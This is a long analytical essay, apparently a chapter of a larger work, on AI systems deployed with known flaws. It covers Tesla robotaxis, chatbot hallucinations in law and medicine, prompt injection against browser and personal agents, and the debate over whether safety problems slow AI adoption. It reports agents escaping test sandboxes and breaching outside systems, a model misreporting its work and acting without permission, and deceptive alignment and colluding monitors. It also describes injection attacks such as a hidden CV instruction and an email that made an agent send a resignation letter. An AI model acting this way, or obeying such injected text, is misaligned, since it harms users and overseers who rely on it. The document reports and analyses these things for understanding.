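Tesla became much more cautious when it had no driver to blame. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a Tesla employee in each car to monitor it. The company began removing these monitors around the start of 2026, and by June it had extended the unmonitored service to the whole Austin area, according to HNGN's *Tesla Expands Service of Unsupervised Robotaxis To Entire Austria [sic] Metro Area* (2026).

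Tesla's Robotaxi fleet is still small. NHTSA put it at about 1,000 vehicles in October 2026, while reviewing a petition that alleged the cars were speeding in school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Tesla expanded its Houston service area that month with only 34 cars to cover it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

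In July Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because at the national rate of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, ordinary drivers would have about a 75% chance of covering that distance without injuring anyone. By September 3 the total had passed a million miles (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla would need about four million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

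That month Tesla also put into service the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi. Cybercabs crashed eight times in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the crashes happened during driverless service, at about 5 mph or less. The two that injured people happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The low speeds in the driverless crashes are somewhat reassuring, though they don't show who was at fault.

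The robotaxis count as *delayed* until 2025 and as *restricted* since. Tesla had about 1,000 cars in the robotaxi service, where it would take most of the blame for a crash, while 2.88 million cars with FSD were on the road with their owners responsible. Liability may not fully explain the gap, because a car with nobody to correct it also has to be far more reliable to finish its trips. That second reason applies only to the robotaxis. In the cars it sold, Tesla relied on owners to correct the software's mistakes, and it continued to do so for years after the NTSB had told it that the owners weren't watching.

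## Chatbots and AI agents released with known flaws, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it warned that the program sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." Like Tesla, OpenAI left users to catch the mistakes. Within three years, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, and lawyers and doctors were using such programs at work. From 2025, AI companies also released agents that browse the web, send email and spend money. These agents can treat text on a web page as an order from their user. The developers have admitted both flaws in writing.

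### Invented facts

A language model writes by predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. A false sentence can look as likely as a true one, especially when the subject rarely appears in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer.

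A test could discourage guessing by deducting *k* points for each wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right then gains from answering only when

*p* > (1 − *p*) × *k*.

If *k* is 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. But it would then leave more questions unanswered, and users might find that more annoying than a mistake they don't notice.

In 2023, two New York lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Newspapers around the world covered the case, so few lawyers could claim afterwards to be unaware of the risk.

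Lawyers used AI more afterward. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, 30% of respondents reported using AI tools, up from 11% a year earlier, although about three quarters named accuracy as a concern. Products made for lawyers made fewer errors than a general chatbot but were still unreliable. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that look up real cases before answering. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions.

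The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI fabricated. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by two or three a day. At that rate, it would have passed 1,000 by the summer of 2026. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves. The total is tiny compared with the millions of documents that courts receive, but the database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court then discussed.

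Invented citations in court filings are unusually easy to catch because the other side's lawyers have a strong reason to check them, but medical notes have no opposing side to do this. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a note-taking tool from Nabla, built on OpenAI's transcription program Whisper. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper for high-risk decisions. Researchers had found that Whisper inserted invented words or sentences into about 1% of the recordings they tested, and they judged nearly 40% of those inventions harmful or concerning. Nabla said it knew of the problem and was working on it. Nabla also deleted the original recordings, so doctors couldn't check a note against what the patient had said.

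In the American Medical Association's survey for 2024, 66% of doctors used some form of AI at work, up from 38% in 2023. The most common uses were paperwork, and only 12% used AI to help with diagnosis. This is consistent with doctors keeping an unreliable tool away from the most dangerous decisions, but they may also have wanted to get rid of paperwork most. Patients have been less careful. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. That month it launched a health service that users can connect to their medical records, and said it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

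Chatbots for the general public count as *ignored* for this flaw, because a warning notice doesn't limit how people use them. Professional use counts as *restricted*, at least formally, because lawyers already had a duty to check what they file and doctors are responsible for their notes. The lawyers' cases in Charlotin's database show how often that restriction fails when the person checking is busy and the text looks right.

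### Why an agent obeys the wrong person

An agent works from one long text that contains its developer's rules, its user's request and whatever it has fetched, such as an email or a web page. An attacker who controls part of that text can put instructions in it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of software that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow that instruction as if the recruiter had written it.

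The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and comes from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a website form. Programmers can stop that attack completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because they process instructions and data alike as text from which to predict what comes next.

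Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, or mark outside text as untrusted. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they don't reliably prevent it. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Adversarial examples remain unsolved for similar reasons, though they are usually harder to make than malicious instructions.

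David C wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully fixed, and that if a system couldn't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). Following this advice would keep unreliable systems out of high-stakes uses, but he doubted that developers would follow it. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, companies built databases into their websites anyway, and attacks peaked around 2010. Safer methods became standard only after a decade of break-ins.

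Two weeks later OpenAI agreed, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'" The company had released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, that October. It had been working on defenses since long before the launch, so it clearly knew about the problem.

OpenAI defended its agent mainly by finding attacks first and training the agent to resist them. To find them, it trained a language model to write hostile text, try it on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the text before trying again. In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. This method is adversarial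 training, and it has the same weakness against new attacks here as in image recognition.

Prompt injection still appears to be unsolved. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security group OWASP, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days by exploiting the same underlying flaw, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker had found injections that spread like a computer worm, with hijacked agents copying the hostile text into their own emails and files. This happened only in simulations, according to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*.

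Models have become much harder to hijack, however. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol, one of its cheaper models, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads (Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one attempt in 35 still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts, since 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50.

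A small failure rate also matters more in a product with many users. Suppose that 10 million people use such an agent and 1% of them come across one hostile text in a year. The agent would obey

100,000 × 2.87% ≈ 2,900

of those texts. The true number could be much lower, because ordinary criminals may write worse attacks than OpenAI's testers do. It could also be higher if hijacking agents becomes profitable and criminals start doing it in bulk.

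### From browsers to personal agents

Prompt injection delayed the wide release of Anthropic's first browser agent, Claude for Chrome, by about four months. In August 2025 Anthropic gave the agent to only 1,000 paying testers, saying it needed to deal with the flaw before a wider release. In its own tests, attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defenses and 11.2% of the time with them. It also blocked the agent from financial websites. By December it had opened the agent to all its paying subscribers, with the risk reduced but still present. Claude for Chrome was one of the agents that researchers successfully attacked in July 2026.

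OpenAI released its Atlas browser without such a delay. Several researchers soon showed that a few words in a shared document could redirect its agent, Fortune (2025) reported. Brave, a rival browser company, had disclosed a similar problem in Perplexity's Comet browser before Atlas came out.

| Date | What people said about the flaw | What companies released |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Researchers describe and name prompt injection | |
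| August 2025 | Anthropic publishes an 11.2% success rate for attacks | Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 testers |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI's Atlas |
| December 2025 | Britain's cyber security centre and OpenAI doubt that anyone will ever fully fix it | Claude for Chrome, to all paying subscribers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI discloses injections that copy themselves | OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse |
| December 2026 | | Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month |

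Dots are personal agents that can browse, send email and make purchases without being asked, using any accounts their owner has connected, according to a Fortune report of December 2026. Muse is Meta's competing product. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported. Meta clearly didn't limit Muse to a small group of testers, though some of those people probably used it only once.

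In December 2025 OpenAI advised people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts when a task didn't need them, and to avoid broad requests such as reading their email and doing whatever was necessary. Nine months later it was selling an agent whose main attraction is that it can act on its owner's email without being asked. The models had improved, so the newer product may be no more dangerous than the older one. But when the companies moved from agents that browse to agents that spend money, they still didn't have the fix that both OpenAI and the British government doubted would ever come.

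### Break-ins without an attacker

Several agents caused trouble in 2026 although nobody seems to have hijacked them. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

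Other models entered real companies' systems while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see everything they could do, which left the isolation as the main protection.

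According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth by September 9. Two of the affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

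Three or four incidents in 141,000 runs is a very low rate, and companies run these tests partly to find out what a model might do before they release it. But the reviews came after the break-ins. Some victims hadn't noticed the break-ins and so couldn't have reported them, which suggests that published cases are a minimum.

### Permissions and confirmations

The most common restraint on agents is having to get the user's confirmation before acting. OpenAI's Atlas agent is supposed to do this before it completes a purchase or sends an email. If the safeguard works, a hijacked agent can't spend anything without the user's approval. No law required this restriction, and OpenAI offers it as a protection against prompt injection, so the flaw itself caused the restriction. It is a fairly clear case of *restricted*.

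Confirmation requests have the same weakness as driver assistance. Someone who has approved 200 sensible requests will probably not read the next one closely. An agent that needs approval for everything also saves its owner little time, so companies have a reason to require approval less often as their products improve. A personal agent that acts on its own initiative is useful mainly because it doesn't keep asking for approval.

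Ordinary software limits that the model can't override are stricter and don't depend on anyone's attention. David C recommends them and repeats a rule two programmers discussed, that a model should lose any power a stranger wouldn't have when it reads something from that stranger. After reading an email from outside the company, an agent could summarize it but couldn't pay an invoice. The rule would block most of the attacks described here, including the resignation letter. It would also prevent much of what people want from a personal agent, such as paying a bill that arrives by email.

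Personal agents count as *restricted* at best. Owners have to connect an account before the agent can use it, but such a product would need that permission even if prompt injection didn't exist.

### A withdrawal ordered by Washington

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare (October 2026). The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

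Because the government caused this interruption, it is almost no evidence of whether companies hold back unsafe AI voluntarily. It does show that a government can cut customers off from a leading model in a day, even without a licensing law. The closest label for this case is *delayed*. The same government did not generally oppose fast AI development. In September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

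### OpenAI's pauses and the model it didn't release

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in three months. The first halt followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and was therefore slowing the model down (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives both developments as reasons for strengthening its monitoring and security. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

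The second halt began on September 25. Five days earlier, an agent in a test environment had got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run for good, 北京商报 reported, but the public versions of ChatGPT kept working as usual. On the day it announced the halt, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer.

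OpenAI chose to make these pauses without an order from any state, and it made the first only after its models had broken into someone else's systems. The closest category is *Withdrawn after harm*, although OpenAI withdrew a training program and kept its products on sale.

GPT-6.1 Astra is much better evidence that unreliability keeps AI systems from being released. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not, because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two kinds of safety test. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026,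 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI found a flaw before release and gave up a more capable product because of it. The label is *delayed*, and the flaw caused the decision more directly than in almost any other case since the airport trials of 2002. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure, because it had just reported a series of incidents and its president was due at the White House the next day. Another rogue agent would have harmed OpenAI itself, in reputation and probably through regulation, whereas a made-up citation in a lawyer's filing doesn't harm the chatbot's developer in that way.

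The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*), 50 days after it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Some early testers complained that the new model got stuck in loops or declared a task finished too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed its last-minute improvements.

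### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend, and to protect the finished model from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

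He announced two other limits in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

The flaw most directly explains the release pause, because Anthropic said that weak filters were the obstacle and that it would continue only once they were better. The training delay was more of a choice, because Anthropic raised its own standard and then found that it fell short. A company with a lower standard could have started training in November. Both the pause and the delay count as *delayed*, provided that Anthropic keeps to them.

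*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily check that. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which would be a lot to give up just to keep up a pretense.

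Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown, modeled the effect of the six-week delay. In their model, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue during the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They think this estimate is slightly too low.

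The 14-day wait is shorter but would have a larger effect, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Amodei and the forecasters can both be right about the six-week delay, because Anthropic could lose a large part of its lead over competitors while the arrival of dangerous AI barely changes.

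## The argument over whether safety problems slow AI down by themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the autumn of 2026, roughly as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would have predicted. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that companies will keep people in charge of AI mainly because doing so is profitable. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. They expect AI to change the economy over decades. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, replied later in 2025 that safety problems wouldn't slow anyone down for long.

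### Old statistics and a sepsis alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. These systems have spread widely, but most use regression, a decades-old method that adds up a few facts about a person, each with its own weight. Few use anything more complex, and none uses transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that high-stakes uses lag decades behind the latest methods. They think safety is a major reason, because testers can't foresee everything a complicated model might do.

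The list is better evidence of caution about which methods to use than of caution about where to use them. A defendant wrongly labelled dangerous is no better off because a simple formula made the error instead of a neural network, and the harm in Robodebt came from simple division. Agencies also have practical reasons to prefer regression, since it is cheap, works with little data, and can be followed by a judge. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the reasons for the lag need more research. The lag also has exceptions, such as the Dutch tax office, which was using a self-learning model to select parents for checks by 2013.

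Their example of what goes wrong with complex models is a tool from Epic, which makes patient-record software for hospitals. The tool was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

The model was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Suppose 100 patients in the old records had sepsis, and doctors had recognized and started treating 60 of them. A model that flagged only patients with a prescription would correctly identify those 60 in a test. On the ward, doctors would already know about those patients, and the model would miss the 40 who most needed an alarm.

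In this example, the tool was already in use on patients when it failed. It had passed the kind of test that is supposed to come before use, but the test was faulty. The example therefore supports the claim that complex models are hard to check, but counts against the claim that a system has to prove reliable before anyone gives it consequential work. It also isn't a clean test of the natural brake, because nobody seems to have documented the flaw before hospitals installed the tool, so it wasn't a known flaw at the time.

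### Markets, regulators and an exception

Driverless cars give Narayanan and Kapoor a stronger case. They compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber, find that the more careful companies did better in the market, and think they did better because they were careful. That is plausible for Cruise, but Waymo also had a head start and a rich parent company, and Uber and Cruise suffered in the market only after their cars had killed or badly injured someone. Tesla, which they call aggressive, was still selling Full Self-Driving in late 2026.

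Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that markets are enough. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies once competed by cutting corners on safety, because other people bore the harm from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost, which in effect raises the deployer's share *s* of the harm. They attribute part of the slow spread of AI in medicine to regulators, and say that "we can and must regulate" new high-stakes uses as they appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. It led to new rules for halting trading, so this restraint also came after the damage.

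Citing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to show that regulators can relax leaves out part of its argument. Much of the slowness it describes comes from required approvals and the threat of losing a license, and the limits that lawmakers write for AI are also government action, not a result of safety problems alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for social media, whose recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, arguably neglected safety, and met little resistance from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think social media differs from cars because people can easily blame a crash on a car, while researchers still disagree about what social media does to its users. They add that society has had a century to decide what it expects of carmakers. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social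 media.

This exception covers many cases. Passport offices accepted printed photographs for years partly because a successful fraud left no visible victim, and a patient may never learn that software invented a sentence in their medical notes. Being able to assign blame also isn't enough unless the person blamed can stop the system and loses something by keeping it. Everybody who received a Robodebt letter knew who had sent it, and the scheme still ran for more than four years.

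### Europe's postponed gate

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, as one legal limit. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Developers of such systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

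High-risk systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an official guide to that duty, lists adversarial examples among the attacks developers should take measures against. Nobody can fully prevent these, so the strictness of the duty depends largely on what regulators accept as appropriate. Before using a high-risk system, public authorities must assess its effect on fundamental rights, as must companies that use one to judge people's credit or set insurance prices, according to a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The Dutch tax office never made such an assessment of its childcare model.

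For most of the listed uses, though, developers check their own systems, with biometric systems the main exception. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes a procedure based on "internal control," which involves no outside body, according to the full wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A self-check can still force a careless company to look for problems, but it may miss them. Epic's tool had also done well in internal tests.

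None of these high-risk duties applied when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, and they still didn't in December 2026. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late, countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and going ahead anyway would have been too expensive. In the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister from Cyprus, which was chairing the talks, also called the change a step toward a more competitive Europe.

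Companies could keep selling high-risk systems in the meantime, and many of those systems will be exempt from the duties even after 2027. A system that is on the market before the new date is exempt, as are later copies of it, unless its developer significantly changes the design. The exemption ends on August 2, 2030, for systems intended for public authorities. A welfare agency could therefore start using a fraud-scoring program in November 2027 and run it for nearly three years before the program had to comply. A bank could use an exempt credit-scoring program indefinitely.

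The exemption may even discourage repairs, because a system redesigned to remove a flaw must meet all the requirements, while the flawed original does not have to.

Europe is still regulating AI. The act's first bans have applied since February 2025, and the law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Some companies may have held back products because they expected the high-risk rules to start on time, though it is hard to know how many. But rules that haven't started can explain only a little of the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor saw in 2025.

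### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for studying the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can consult ChatGPT just by opening it. One of the project's writers, a doctor in the San Francisco area, says he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly, often by typing in a treatment plan and asking what they might have missed.

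This objection is serious because individual doctors may start using a chatbot at work even if a hospital committee refuses to buy one. Suppose a hospital has 200 doctors, each with a 5% chance of starting. If they decide independently, about ten will start, and the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000.

The project's best-known figure, that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, is much weaker than the argument. The survey behind it admitted only doctors who already used general-purpose chatbots, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). It had 107 respondents, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024), so about 81 doctors said they used chatbots for clinical decisions. If a third of all doctors used chatbots at the time, the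 share of all doctors who did so would have been about 25%. Nearly all the respondents (97%) also said they checked the answers in some way.

Other surveys report lower use. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, a survey of about 1,000 British family doctors, found that 20% used such tools in their practice. That sample wasn't random either. The project also reports that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, while the American Bar Association's 2024 survey put it at 30%. According to the project, 51% of government employees use AI at least several times a week, but that figure doesn't show what they use it for.

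Use has grown quickly since then, as the project predicted. By 2026, 81% of American doctors used AI at work, more than double the share in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The survey had nearly 1,700 respondents, Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports. (The trade publication Becker's describes the 81% as "awareness or use," so it may include some doctors who don't use AI themselves.)

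The breakdown by task partly supports each side. In the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, only 17% of doctors said they used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care, up from about 6% in 2023. Doctors seem slower to use AI for diagnosis, the most dangerous task. But a wrong summary of the recommended treatment can also hurt a patient, and the use of AI for summaries spread to far more doctors within three years.

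Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many people use AI, but not for much of their time. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of working hours is a good measure of AI's effect on the economy but a poor measure of the harm it could do, since a doctor can ask about a drug in half a minute. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer at the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a urinary infection without mentioning that his imaginary patient was pregnant. It recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus. His company sells reference works to doctors, so he had an interest in the result, but a busy doctor could easily leave out the same detail.

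The boldest adopters don't always win, and in driverless taxis they mostly failed. A driverless taxi company needs thousands of cars, a permit and the public's patience, and it can lose the permit and the patience in a day. The project's argument works best for cheap, general tools that one person can adopt without anyone's permission. It also applies to AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, the groups the project considers most important. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because so much about it is secret, so their argument is no reason to worry less about military AI.

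They have since described their thesis more modestly. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that its core is a way of thinking about how technology and society affect each other, rather than any particular forecast, and call it "a very weak claim." That makes the thesis hard to refute but less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether hospitals will wait for a safe product. Their 2026 paper with Rabanser, which recommends minimum reliability scores for AI agents, doesn't retract the earlier claim.

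### A system that passes every test

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument from systems that make mistakes to misalignment, in which a capable AI system acts against people's intentions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

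Other researchers had made similar arguments. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told the research group AI Impacts in 2019 that he saw about a 90% chance of AI turning out safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected gradual progress and thought researchers would correct problems along the way. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that if you realize a system isn't safe, you just don't build it. Robodebt is a discouraging precedent for that claim, but it doesn't refute it, because LeCun was talking about machines far more capable than any in use.

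The AI Futures Project answers the paperclip example with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X. In July 2025 Grok's developer instructed it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking how literally it would apply the instruction. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours before the company briefly took it down. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Grok failed in public, that the company did pull it, and that nobody had put it in charge of anything. Yet in the same month the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's developer.

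A harder problem for the extension is a system that behaves well until the stakes rise. Suppose that one new system in ten has a serious defect, and that its owners try each system on 500 minor tasks. If the defect ruins one task in 100 at random, a defective system has only a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66% chance of getting through all 500. When a system does get through, the chance that it is defective falls from 10% to

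(0.1 × 0.0066) ÷ (0.1 × 0.0066 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07%.

Now suppose that the defect shows only in high-stakes situations. Every defective system then passes all 500 minor tasks, so the chance that a given system is defective is still 10%, and another 5,000 minor tasks wouldn't change that. A machine can have this kind of defect without scheming. The fingerprint readers fooled by gelatin fingers in 2002 had one.

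Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem, which researchers call deceptive alignment, and accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one." Developers already test for it, and can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behavior, or use other AI systems to detect deception. A deceptive model that gets through will still face the ordinary controls that organizations put on important decisions, such as limits on who can move money.

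OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less honest than its predecessor in tests, fits this answer well, but it is evidence only about dishonesty that the tests could detect. Engineers usually improve a product by studying its failures, and successful deception hides the failures they need to study. Even if dishonesty is an engineering problem, it may not be solved soon. Adversarial examples are an engineering problem too, and companies have been deploying vulnerable systems since 2013. FAR.AI's worry that a laboratory will adjust a failed model until it passes also applies to honesty tests.

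The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and access limits are useful, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable than people, but it doubts that this will last. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies that face such opponents spend much of their effort making sure their own people are loyal. The project thinks that developers of very capable AI will likewise need systems that won't try to get around the controls. Using AI to watch AI won't help if the watching system is misaligned too, since the two might cooperate.

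The disagreement about deception depends largely on how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people working with AI will keep up with any AI working alone. The project wrote in 2025 that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years and leave people far behind. Evidence from welfare offices and police stations can't settle which forecast is right. It can only help show whether organizations act on warnings they have already received, which now include the warning about deception.

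They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one whose true probability might be zero, and warn against drastic measures that would concentrate control over AI in a few hands. The project compares this view to that of people in early 2020 who thought the new coronavirus was too uncertain a threat to prepare for. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right, because it would be too risky for the United States to slow its defenses while its rivals speed up.

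Despite their disagreement, the two main camps both want AI companies to disclose more about their systems, and both want governments to protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents."
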